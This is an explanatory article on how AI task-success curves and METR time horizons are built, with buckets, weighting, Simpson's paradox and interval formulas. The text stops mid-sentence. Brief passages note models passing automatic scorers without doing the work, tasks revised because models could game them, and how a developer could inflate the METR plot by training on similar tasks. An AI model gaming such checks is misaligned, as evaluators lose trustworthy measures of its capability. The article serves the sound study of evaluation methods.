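# Success rates by task difficulty: grouping, weighting and fitting when the groups are unequal

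## From task results to a curve of success against difficulty

A success curve relates the difficulty of a task to the probability that an AI model completes it. Evaluators build one by giving a model many tasks, recording which it completes, and fitting a curve that falls from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near 0% on the hardest. They use the difficulty at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%, as a one-number summary of what the model can do.

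The best-known curves of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI models. METR orders its tasks, most of them in software, by how long they take a skilled human. For each model, it reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and noted that many leading AI developers have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their systems need.

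Governments and campaigners read these curves too. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip writes that METR's chart of the results is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned synthesis of research on AI risk. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders.

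### From runs to a success rate

One task in METR's suite gives the model data files in JSON, a common text format, and examples of the same data in another layout. The model has to work out the conversion rules from the examples and write a Python script that applies them. Each attempt at the task is called a run. The model works step by step through software that supplies it with tools, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text. An automatic scorer then marks the run as a success or a failure.

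Some tasks, such as making a program faster, produce a number and have no natural pass mark. Kwa and colleagues converted these numbers to pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. For most of these tasks, the threshold was the target score that the human testers had aimed for. For a set of eight-hour research tasks, it was the average score that humans reached in seven to nine hours. Models can also sometimes pass the scorer without doing the work. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.

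A language model's output varies between attempts, so evaluators repeat each task. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per model on each task; METR now launches six. If a model passes six of eight runs on the JSON task, its success rate there is 75%. To plot that rate on a curve, an evaluator also needs the task's difficulty label, which for METR is the time the task takes a human.

### Human time and its logarithmic scale

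To measure human time, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR keeps the successful ones and takes their geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is 70. Doubling and halving cancel out in a geometric mean, so one slow worker moves the label less than with an ordinary average.

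The JSON task's label, 56 minutes, is the average time of the people who finished it. In the 2025 data, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at tasks other than the very short ones succeeded, so the averages leave out about half the attempts. Where METR has no usable human timing, as for 29% of the tasks in the current suite, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length instead. METR's standard analysis treats all the labels as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, set out to relax that assumption.

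The label also depends on which humans did the work. METR's testers start each task without prior context, as a freelancer or a new employee would. On real fixes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The time the model spends is a separate measure, and is usually several times shorter than the human time on tasks the model completes.

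METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a ratio of 108,000 to 1. On a linear axis one metre long, every task under an hour would sit in the first 3.3 centimetres. METR therefore plots human time on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes the same width. The full range is a little under 17 doublings, and the interval from one second to 30 seconds is as wide as the one from one hour to 30 hours.

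Besides being convenient, a logarithmic scale for human time has empirical support. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates fall roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises, and the line accounts for about four fifths of the variation. Equal widths on this axis are equal ratios of human time, but they need not be equal steps in latent difficulty, which is how hard tasks are for AI models, judged by the models' own results.

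### What METR's suite contains

The suite has three parts. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of single steps in a developer's work, such as the three-second task of identifying which of four files is a shell script. Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) covers most of the range of task lengths above that. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code to make a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster. RE-Bench contains research engineering problems in machine learning, all labeled as eight hours long.

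| Part | Human time | Tasks in 2025 | Tasks in version 1.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

METR released version 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scorers had errors or models could too easily game the result. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

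The 228 tasks belong to 79 task families. A family is a set of similar tasks, such as several levels of the same puzzle, whose outcomes tend to be correlated. Families contain between one and 20 tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described version 1.1 of the task suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were passing almost every task. Since May, the standing page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The statistical reanalyses of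 2026 still use version 1.1.

### Buckets, the success curve and the time horizon

An evaluator who has a success rate and a difficulty label for every task can summarize the results in two ways. The simpler is to sort the tasks into buckets by difficulty and average the success rates in each bucket. Nguyen and Fithian did something close to this when they checked their fitted curves against the raw results. Each of their buckets spans a factor of four in human time, with centres at 1 minute, 4 minutes, 16 minutes and so on. The JSON task, at 56 minutes, falls in the bucket from 32 to 128 minutes. If that bucket held only two other tasks, one the model always passed and one it always failed, its success rate would be the mean of the JSON task's 75%, 100% and 0%, or about 58%.

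The other way is to fit a curve directly to the tasks, each at its own human time. METR does this, using a logistic curve, a standard S-shape, so its headline numbers involve no buckets at all. (Buckets often reappear when someone plots the data next to the curve, which makes it easy to think that the curve runs through them.)

Nguyen and Fithian define a model's success curve at human time *t* as the probability that a run succeeds on a task drawn at random from all tasks with that human time. They assume that this probability always falls as *t* grows, so each level of success corresponds to exactly one human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

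A hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. On a chart with human time from one second to 30 hours along the bottom and success from 0% to 100% up the side, its logistic curve starts almost flat near 100% and is still at 97% for one-minute tasks. It then falls through 80% at 12 minutes, 50% at one hour and 20% at five hours, and flattens out again to about 5% at 30 hours. The fivefold gap is typical of the 2025 results, where Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

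Individual tasks scatter widely around such a curve. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate at a given length is an average over tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, rather than its chance of success on each task. A different choice of tasks of the same length could change that average.

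A model can succeed at tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the 2025 results and succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* first describes the horizon, inaccurately, as the longest task a model has managed, then sets out the actual method.

A horizon also depends on the task suite used to measure it. When METR moved to version 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new set of tasks and chance variation between runs, with a small part due to new testing software. The gap between horizons on a suite and in everyday work can be far larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected METR horizons with data on how AI performs in everyday work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projections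 were 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. Naam inferred the METR figures from a broader index of capability, which may explain some of the gap, but that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 33.

### Unequal buckets, families and runs

Three counts can be uneven in a dataset like this, and each causes its own kind of trouble.

The buckets differ most visibly in their number of tasks. In version 1.1, 66 tasks take a human 30 seconds or less and 31 take eight hours or more. A plain average over the suite therefore depends on the task mix (the share of tasks in each bucket) as well as on the model. Adding 50 easy tasks raises the score without any change in what the model can do at a given difficulty. A fitted curve accounts for difficulty, so adding easy tasks doesn't automatically raise it, but the curve is poorly constrained where there are few tasks.

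Uneven families are harder to spot. Twenty levels of one puzzle count as twenty tasks in the dataset, but a model that solves one level can probably solve most of them, so they provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated tasks. A bucket can seem to have plenty of tasks when most of them come from a single family, and its success rate then mainly reflects whether the model is good at that puzzle.

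The number of runs per task varies for incidental reasons, such as crashes in the testing software. If an analyst pools all the runs in a bucket, a task with sixteen runs counts twice as much as a task with eight. The extra runs give a more precise success rate for that task, but no information about how the model would do on other tasks of the same length. In METR's data, they often add little information even about the task itself. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent once human time is known, about 60% of model-task pairs would show all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%.

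## How unequal group sizes distort a score or a plot

An overall score is usually the plain average of a model's success rates over all the tasks in a suite. Each bucket contributes to that average in proportion to its size:

overall score = (share of tasks in bucket 1 × success rate in bucket 1) + (share of tasks in bucket 2 × success rate in bucket 2) + …

Only the success rates depend on the model, because whoever assembled the suite determined the shares. Sun, Yu and colleagues derive the same result without buckets in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), where they write a benchmark score as the average height of a model's success curve over the difficulties of the benchmark's questions.

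A hypothetical model A succeeds at a task of *t* minutes with probability 1/(1 + *t*/16), which is a logistic curve on the logarithmic time scale with a 50% horizon of 16 minutes. Two suites each have 100 tasks, with lengths of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. The easy-heavy suite has mostly short tasks and the hard-heavy suite has mostly long ones.

| Human time | A's success rate | Easy-heavy suite: tasks | Easy-heavy suite: solved on average | Hard-heavy suite: tasks | Hard-heavy suite: solved on average |
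|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 94% | 60 | 56.5 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 4 minutes | 80% | 20 | 16.0 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 16 minutes | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 64 minutes | 20% | 6 | 1.2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 256 minutes | 6% | 4 | 0.2 | 60 | 3.5 |
| All tasks | | 100 | 78.9 | 100 | 21.1 |

A scores 79% on the easy-heavy suite and 21% on the hard-heavy one. Its success rate in each bucket is the same in both, so the whole 58-point difference comes from the task mix. (Averaging the five bucket rates directly would give 50% for either suite.)

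Real benchmarks are uneven too, though less so than these two suites. Sun and colleagues examined 25 popular benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and medicine. They used the results of many models to estimate how hard each question is, and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. They then calculated the average distance the questions would have to move along that scale to be evenly spread. This distance was at least 0.1 for ten of the benchmarks, and the highest was 0.18, for ScienceQA. It is about 0.32 for each of the two example suites.

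The scale for this measure is relative to each benchmark's own questions, so a benchmark can have an even spread without being moderate in difficulty. CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for AI agents, had the most even spread of the 25, at 0.04. But *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that its easiest tasks had pass rates between 30% and 70%. On another agent benchmark in that study, the easiest tasks had pass rates of roughly 70% to 100%, so a score of 50% would mean quite different things on the two benchmarks.

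A coding benchmark can contain too much of one kind of work without the overall solve rate showing it. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark full of small fixes, each in a single place in a simple codebase, with too few tasks that require changes in several places. The paper suggests reporting results separately for each quarter of the difficulty range.

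### Counts and rates on a plot

Unequal buckets can also distort a chart if its bars show how many tasks the model solved. For model A on the easy-heavy suite, the bars would show about 56, 16, 5, 1 and 0 solved tasks, while the success rates are 94%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 6%. Between the one-minute and four-minute buckets, the count drops by 72% but the rate by only 15%. Someone who mistook the bars for a success curve would see them fall to half their starting height before four minutes, but A's success rate doesn't reach 50% until 16 minutes.

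On the hard-heavy suite, the bars for the same model would be about 4, 5, 5, 4 and 4. The chart is nearly flat because the growing number of tasks almost exactly offsets the falling success rate, so longer tasks look no harder for A than short ones.

METR's 2025 suite would produce a different artefact. Kwa and colleagues note that it has a gap between the very short SWAA tasks, which mostly take 2 to 15 seconds, and the HCAST tasks, which mostly take more than four minutes. A chart of the number of tasks solved at each length would dip in that gap for any model that can do both kinds, because the gap contains few tasks.

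Dividing each count in a chart by the number of tasks in its bucket corrects the distortion and gives the success rate. Having few tasks in a bucket makes that rate noisier but does not bias it.

Suppose A gets one run at each of the four 256-minute tasks in the easy-heavy suite, and the outcomes are independent. Its observed success rate will be 0% about 78% of the time, 25% about 20% of the time, and higher otherwise. Over many repetitions with new tasks, these results average out to the true rate of 6%, though no single result can equal it. The typical error is about 12 percentage points with four tasks and 3 points with the 60 tasks of the hard-heavy suite.

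All this assumes that the tasks in the bucket are a fair sample of tasks of that length. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where they probably weren't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, succeeded on about 60% of METR's tasks of one to two hours and on none of those of two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A model that can do a quarter of all tasks of that length would fail all six about 18% of the time, even if the tasks were unrelated. Because these tasks were so alike, a weakness in cybersecurity could also explain the zero.

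### When the better model scores lower

Model B succeeds at a task of *t* minutes with probability 1/(1 + *t*/64), so its 50% horizon is four times as long as A's. Its success rates in the five buckets are 98%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 20%, all higher than A's. But if an evaluator tests B on the hard-heavy suite and A on the easy-heavy one, B scores 40% and A scores 79%, so A appears to be far ahead.

The 39-point lead combines two opposing effects. Moving A from the easy-heavy suite to the hard-heavy one would lower its score by 58 points. Replacing A with B on the hard-heavy suite would then raise the score by 18 or 19 points. The task mix has a larger effect here than the difference between the models, so A leads even though B does better on the same tasks.

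Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a difference that holds within every group reverses once the groups are combined. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) recounts that Colin Blyth gave it that name in 1972, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) retells a well-known example from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the fall of 1973 the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, which looked like discrimination against women. Individual departments showed no such pattern. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

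B can't score below A when both are tested on the same suite, whatever its task mix. B leads 90% to 79% on the easy-heavy suite and 40% to 21% on the hard-heavy one. The reversal occurs only when the models are tested on different mixes, which can happen unintentionally, for instance when an evaluator skips some tasks for some models.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this situation with eight imaginary security products and six types of attack. A third of the product-attack pairs were missing. One weak product faced only easy attacks, while the best product faced mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by their simple averages moved the third-best to first place and the second-best down to fifth. In a separate simulation, where 12 language models all took the same eight sets of tasks, simple averages recovered the true ranking. Kang built the uneven assignment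 into the first simulation, so it shows how the distortion arises but not how often it occurs in real evaluations.

### A reversal in METR's published rates

The success rates that Kwa and colleagues published for each part of METR's suite can produce the same reversal. Their table has no SWAA score for OpenAI's o3. The last column below is each model's simple average over the tasks it has scores for.

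| Model | SWAA (66 tasks) | HCAST (97 tasks) | RE-Bench (7 tasks) | Average over scored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% | 72% |
| o3 | no score | 65% | 40% | 63% |

o3 is ahead in both parts that the two models share, yet its average is nine points lower. Claude's average includes 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, all of which it passed. On the 104 shared tasks alone, Claude averages 54% to o3's 63%.

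o3's missing score is very unlikely to change the order. For Claude to lead on all 170 tasks, o3 would have to score below 86% on SWAA. Every model in the table from the original GPT-4 onwards that has a SWAA score reached at least 97%.

This calculation is only an illustration, and its two models, both from early 2025, have long since been overtaken. METR compares models by their time horizons, not by such averages. On version 1.1 of the suite, it estimates that o3 is well ahead, with a time horizon of 121 minutes against 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

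Updating a suite can shift a simple average in the same way. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had kept the same success rate in each part when METR moved to version 1.1, its average would have dropped from 72% to 69%, because very short tasks make up a smaller share of the new suite. The rates can change too, since the new HCAST tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and writes that the update highlighted how important it is to define which distribution the suite should measure.

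### When success curves cross

Giving every model the same tasks prevents a reversal between A and B, because B is better at every length. In many other pairs, one model is better on short tasks and the other on long ones, so their ranking can depend on the task mix even when both take the same suite.

Model C has the same 50% horizon as A, 16 minutes, but a steeper success curve. Its success rates in the five buckets are 99.6%, 94%, 50%, 6% and 0.4%. C scores 84% to A's 79% on the easy-heavy suite, but 16% to A's 21% on the hard-heavy suite. On a suite with 20 tasks in each bucket, both would score exactly 50%, even though C is more reliable on short tasks and A is more likely to succeed on long ones.

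*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found real models whose averages hid differences of this sort. The study split a set of mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty, trained five models, each on one level, and tested every model on all five levels. The models looked equally capable when their results were averaged over all levels, but their results on individual levels clearly differed.

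Sun and colleagues calculated a limit on how much the task mix can distort the gap between two models. They multiplied how quickly the gap changes as tasks get harder by how far the tasks would have to move along the difficulty scale, on average, to match the target mix (the mix the score is meant to describe). If the gap under the target mix is larger than this limit, the suite must rank the two models correctly.

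The limit can be much larger than the actual error. For A and B, with an even spread over the five buckets as the target mix, the limit on the easy-heavy suite's error in the gap is about 20 points. The actual error is 8 points, because B leads by 11 points on the easy-heavy suite and by 19 on an even one. The true gap of 19 points is smaller than the limit, so the rule can't guarantee the ranking here, even though B is ahead in every bucket.

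With real benchmarks, the effect of changing the mix can be modest. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers drew the questions for a benchmark in several different ways. A model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 points in English (at most 5) and 5 points in Korean (at most 7.3). These shifts are small next to the 58-point gap between the two example suites, but they reversed the order of some pairs of models and changed which model a user would select.

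## Choosing buckets and reading thin ones

A bucket's success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of tasks, depends on where the evaluator puts the bucket's edges. The evaluator can give every bucket the same width in log time, so that each spans, say, a factor of two or four in human time, or vary the widths so that every bucket holds the same number of tasks.

### Where the edges go

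Equal-width buckets can have the same edges for every suite, which makes results from different suites easier to compare, but some buckets will hold very few tasks. Buckets with equal numbers of tasks give rates of similar precision, but their edges move whenever someone adds or removes tasks, and they become very wide where tasks are scarce.

Buckets with equal numbers of tasks would work badly for METR's suite. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, enough for four buckets of 57. The first bucket would contain only SWAA tasks. The second would contain the other nine SWAA tasks, which take 30 seconds or less, and 48 HCAST tasks that take a minute or more. A model that passed all nine SWAA tasks and half of the HCAST tasks would score 58% in this bucket, which is not its success rate on either group.

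The two groups lie on either side of the gap in METR's suite, and Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates across it. The time labels also mean slightly different things on each side. For SWAA, the clock started after people had read the general instructions and stopped as soon as they chose an answer. On HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, recordings showed people spending a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. It makes sense to put a bucket edge in the gap and leave the plot blank there, because a line across it would suggest data that METR doesn't have.

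Bucket width is a compromise. Nguyen and Fithian's buckets each span a factor of four, which is narrow enough to show that the success rates of several older models barely fall between about 2 and 30 minutes. That stretch fills almost exactly two buckets, 2 to 8 minutes and 8 to 32 minutes, and a single bucket covering both would have reduced it to one point.

Much narrower buckets would each hold fewer tasks, and errors in the length labels would put many tasks in the wrong bucket. In its analysis of modelling assumptions, METR estimates that 80% of single human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If a task's true length is at the centre of a factor-of-four bucket, an expert estimate would put it in a different bucket about half the time.

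METR also tried a rolling average, which avoids arbitrary bucket boundaries. For each length, it averages the success rates of all tasks between half and twice that length. But neighbouring points share most of their tasks, so a long, smooth stretch of the line can depend on just a few tasks.

### Where to draw the point

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so the average rate in a wide bucket depends on where its tasks lie within it. Model A from the previous section succeeds at a task of *t* minutes with probability 1/(1 + *t*/16). Suppose a bucket from 4 to 64 minutes holds ten tasks. If eight of them take 8 minutes and two take 32, A passes 60% on average. If eight take 32 minutes and two take 8, it passes 40%. The true rate at the bucket's geometric centre, 16 minutes, is 50%, so the bucket's average plotted there would be 10 percentage points too high in the first case and 10 too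 low in the second.

Drawing the point at the average position of the tasks removes nearly all of this error. The axis is logarithmic, so this average should be the geometric mean. For the easier set, that is 10.6 minutes, where A's curve is at 60%. The ordinary mean, 12.8 minutes, would leave the point about four percentage points above the curve.

Particle physicists have the same problem with their histograms. In *Where to Stick Your Data Points*, Lafferty and Wyatt (1994) showed that a bucket's point belongs where the curve's height equals its average height across the bucket. In one published plot they discuss, the point for the widest bucket was drawn at the bucket's centre and was more than one standard deviation above the predicted curve. When they moved it to the correct position, it lay almost exactly on the curve.

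They also showed that the average position is exactly right if the curve is straight across the bucket, however unevenly the data are spread. A logistic curve is nearly straight around 50% but bends towards its ends. For two tasks of 64 and 1,024 minutes, A's average success rate is 10.8%, but its curve gives 5.9% at the tasks' geometric mean of 256 minutes. The point should be plotted at 133 minutes, where the curve reaches 10.8%. If the tasks took 128 and 512 minutes instead, the error at 256 minutes would shrink from five percentage points to about one.

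Finding the exact position requires knowing the curve, which the evaluator is trying to measure. To check a fitted curve without knowing the exact position, the evaluator can average the curve's predictions for each task in the bucket and compare the result with the observed rate. The horizontal position then affects only how the plot looks.

Nguyen and Fithian plot each bucket's success rate, pooled over all its runs, against the mean human time of its tasks, weighted by the number of runs. Tasks with more runs therefore have more influence on both the point's height and its horizontal position. They draw a 95% interval around each point, a range built by a method meant to include the true rate 95% of the time.

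### Why eight runs are worth less than eight tasks

For these intervals, Nguyen and Fithian use the simplest formula, known as the Wald interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the observed success rate and N is the number of runs in the bucket. The formula treats every run as independent, but runs of the same task tend to agree. In the paper's data, all runs had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with the 60% expected if runs were independent.

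Suppose a bucket has six tasks with eight runs each, and a model passes half of the 48 runs. The Wald interval is 50% plus or minus 14 percentage points. But if all eight runs of each task had the same outcome, the 48 runs would contain no more information than six, and the interval should be plus or minus 40 points.

Real results fall between these extremes. For example, METR reports that tasks near GPT-5's horizon split evenly into always passed, always failed and mixed. If each mixed task had a 50% chance of success, the correlation between two runs of the same task would be two thirds. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of runs per task and ρ is this correlation. With eight runs per task, the divisor is 5.7.

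Eight runs of one task then give about as much information as 1.4 runs on separate tasks. The bucket's 48 runs are equivalent to about 8.5, and its interval widens to plus or minus 34 points. Even this is too narrow if some of the six tasks belong to the same family. Nguyen and Fithian's intervals are only a visual aid. When they formally compare the accuracy of different curves, they treat the 79 task families as the independent units.

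### Reading a bucket of six tasks

The Wald formula has another flaw that matters most in thin buckets. If a model fails all six tasks in a bucket, then p = 0, the square root is zero, and the interval has no width, as if six failures were enough to prove that the model can never do a task of that length.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, instead contains the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result. A model with a success rate of 46% would fail six independent tasks in a row 2.5% of the time. That is the conventional cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, so the exact interval runs from 0% to 46%.

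The Wilson interval is an approximation that is usually somewhat narrower. In the table below, each task counts once, as a pass or a failure.

| Tasks passed | Observed rate | Wald interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 39% | 0% to 46% |
| 1 of 6 | 17% | −13% to 46% | 3% to 56% | 0.4% to 64% |
| 5 of 8 | 63% | 29% to 96% | 31% to 86% | 24% to 91% |
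| 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6% | 0% to 6% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against Wald-type intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies these intervals for large samples, but in small ones they include the true value less often than they should. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. METR's entire suite has 228 tasks, so this advice applies to every bucket in it.

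A better formula doesn't help if the evaluator counts runs instead of tasks. If the model fails all eight runs on each of the six tasks, an exact interval based on the 48 runs goes from 0% to 7%, while one based on the six tasks goes from 0% to 46%. Resampling the tasks, another common way to get an interval, also fails here because every resample contains only zeros.

Measuring very high success rates requires far more tasks. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each bucket. A model that passed all 300 would have an exact interval of 98.8% to 100%, so even a perfect result would barely support a claim of 99%. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of them were broken.

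### The 14 tasks between one and four hours

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. The leading models' time horizons had grown within that range during the year.

Eight of the 14 tasks took one to two hours. The other six took longer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all of them. METR's fitted curve gave the model a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, even though it passed about 60% of the tasks just above that length. According to the post, the low estimate came from the six failures, which pulled the curve below the 95% intervals for the two buckets between 30 minutes and two hours.

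The sudden drop depends partly on the width of the buckets. If the model passed five of the eight shorter tasks, a single bucket from one to four hours would show 5 of 14, or 36%. A curve with a 59-minute horizon and a typical slope gives about 35% at two hours, the centre of that bucket, so the curve and the data agree well in this range when the buckets are wider.

The narrower buckets may still reflect a real difference, even though their exact intervals, 24% to 91% and 0% to 46%, overlap. If five passes fell at random among 14 unrelated tasks, all five would be in the group of shorter tasks only about 3% of the time. Some drop is expected anyway because the other tasks are longer, and the data can't separate the effect of length from a possible weakness in cybersecurity.

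The critic's larger point was that a measure based on so few tasks is easy to game. HCAST's published descriptions show that many of its tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work. A developer could train a model on similar problems, and passing one or two more tasks would noticeably raise the model's horizon. Developers could also do this unintentionally, because they already want their models to be good at these kinds of work.

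The post also questioned whether the logistic curve itself produced the steady exponential growth in METR's chart. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied in the comments that many other curves would give the same trend. A quick fit with a straight line in log time still showed exponential growth, although some of the fits were poor. The researcher attributed the trend to the data, in which tasks are spread roughly evenly over log time, models' raw scores rise roughly steadily, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks.

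Another commenter estimated the horizons using only tasks close to each length, without assuming a shape for the whole curve. The intervals were somewhat wider, but the trend was similar. Fitting a logistic curve gives narrower intervals because it also uses tasks far from the horizon, which is an advantage only if the curve has the right shape.

The critic then suggested defining the horizon as the start of the first bucket in which a model's success rate falls below 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would probably give two hours instead of 59 minutes. But the horizon could then only be a bucket edge, so with these buckets it would either stay the same or change by at least a factor of two, and a single task could cause such a change.

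The post also said that success falls steadily with log time only among tasks under a minute. A commenter removed the SWAA tasks, which are the shortest, and found that success still fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, close to the original 7.2. However, the line explained only about half of the variation, down from 83%. A METR author replied that a narrower range of task lengths should produce this weaker fit, because less of the variation is then due to length.

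METR largely agrees with the critic about the shortage of tasks. One of the original paper's authors commented that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of their list of reasons people overrate or misread time horizons. In its January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR writes that the size of the suite was originally fine but was becoming a problem because it lacked tasks longer than two hours. METR adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

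Later results support both sides. METR's estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the enlarged suite was 60 minutes, almost exactly the original figure. Judged by the new tasks, the six failures had not made the original estimate badly wrong.

But the same weakness reappeared at longer task lengths. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all 228 tasks. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, the horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. So a few tasks can greatly change one model's horizon even without gaming. They have much less effect on a six-year trend, since horizons grew by a factor of thousands over that period.

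### Coarse time labels in SWE-bench Verified

Some benchmarks come with buckets built in. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks taken from real problems in open-source software. Its annotators assigned each task to one of four time ranges, according to how long the fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code.

To apply their method to this benchmark, Kwa and colleagues replaced each time range with its geometric midpoint. They also had people do six of the tasks to check the labels. The task counts below come from Vals AI, which publishes test results for AI models.

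| Time label | Tasks | Time used in the fit | Times of METR's testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 30 minutes | not tested |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 2 hours | two tasks, each 2 to 3 hours |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 8 hours | not tested |

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives slightly different counts, with 196 tasks under 15 minutes and 45 over an hour, which leaves 259 in between. By either count, about nine tenths of the tasks take less than an hour.

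In Vals AI's results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 98%, 97%, 90% and 100% of the tasks in the four buckets, from shortest to longest. The longest bucket has too few tasks to show whether the model does better there than in the bucket before it. The 100% is three tasks out of three, with an exact confidence interval of 29% to 100%, and the 90% is 38 tasks out of 42, with an interval of 77% to 97%.

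The two end buckets are also a problem because each has only one edge, and a midpoint requires two. Kwa and colleagues took 16 hours as the upper limit of the longest bucket, which hardly matters because that bucket has only three tasks. The 3.9-minute midpoint for the shortest bucket corresponds to a lower limit of one minute. A lower limit of five minutes would have given 8.7 minutes, more than doubling the time assigned to 39% of the benchmark.

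The testers' times suggest that even 8.7 minutes would be too short. Only one of the four "under 15 minutes" tasks took less than 15 minutes, and two took more than an hour. The geometric mean of the four times is 33 minutes, over eight times the value in the fit. Four tasks are a small sample, and the testers were less familiar with the code than the labels assume. Still, the labels seem to put tasks in a sensible order. Epoch AI found that they correspond well to the amount of code changed, with the quickest fixes averaging only five changed lines.

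Errors in the shortest bucket mostly affect weaker models, whose horizons are near it. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, far below the shortest time assigned to any task there. OpenAI's later and stronger o1 had horizons of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The assigned times shortened the early horizons but not the later ones, which probably exaggerated the rate of progress. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks.

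## Weighting tasks so that groups count as intended

Evaluators can stop bucket sizes from driving an average by deciding beforehand how much each bucket should count. The shares they choose form the target mix, the mix of tasks that the average should describe. Each task then gets a weight:

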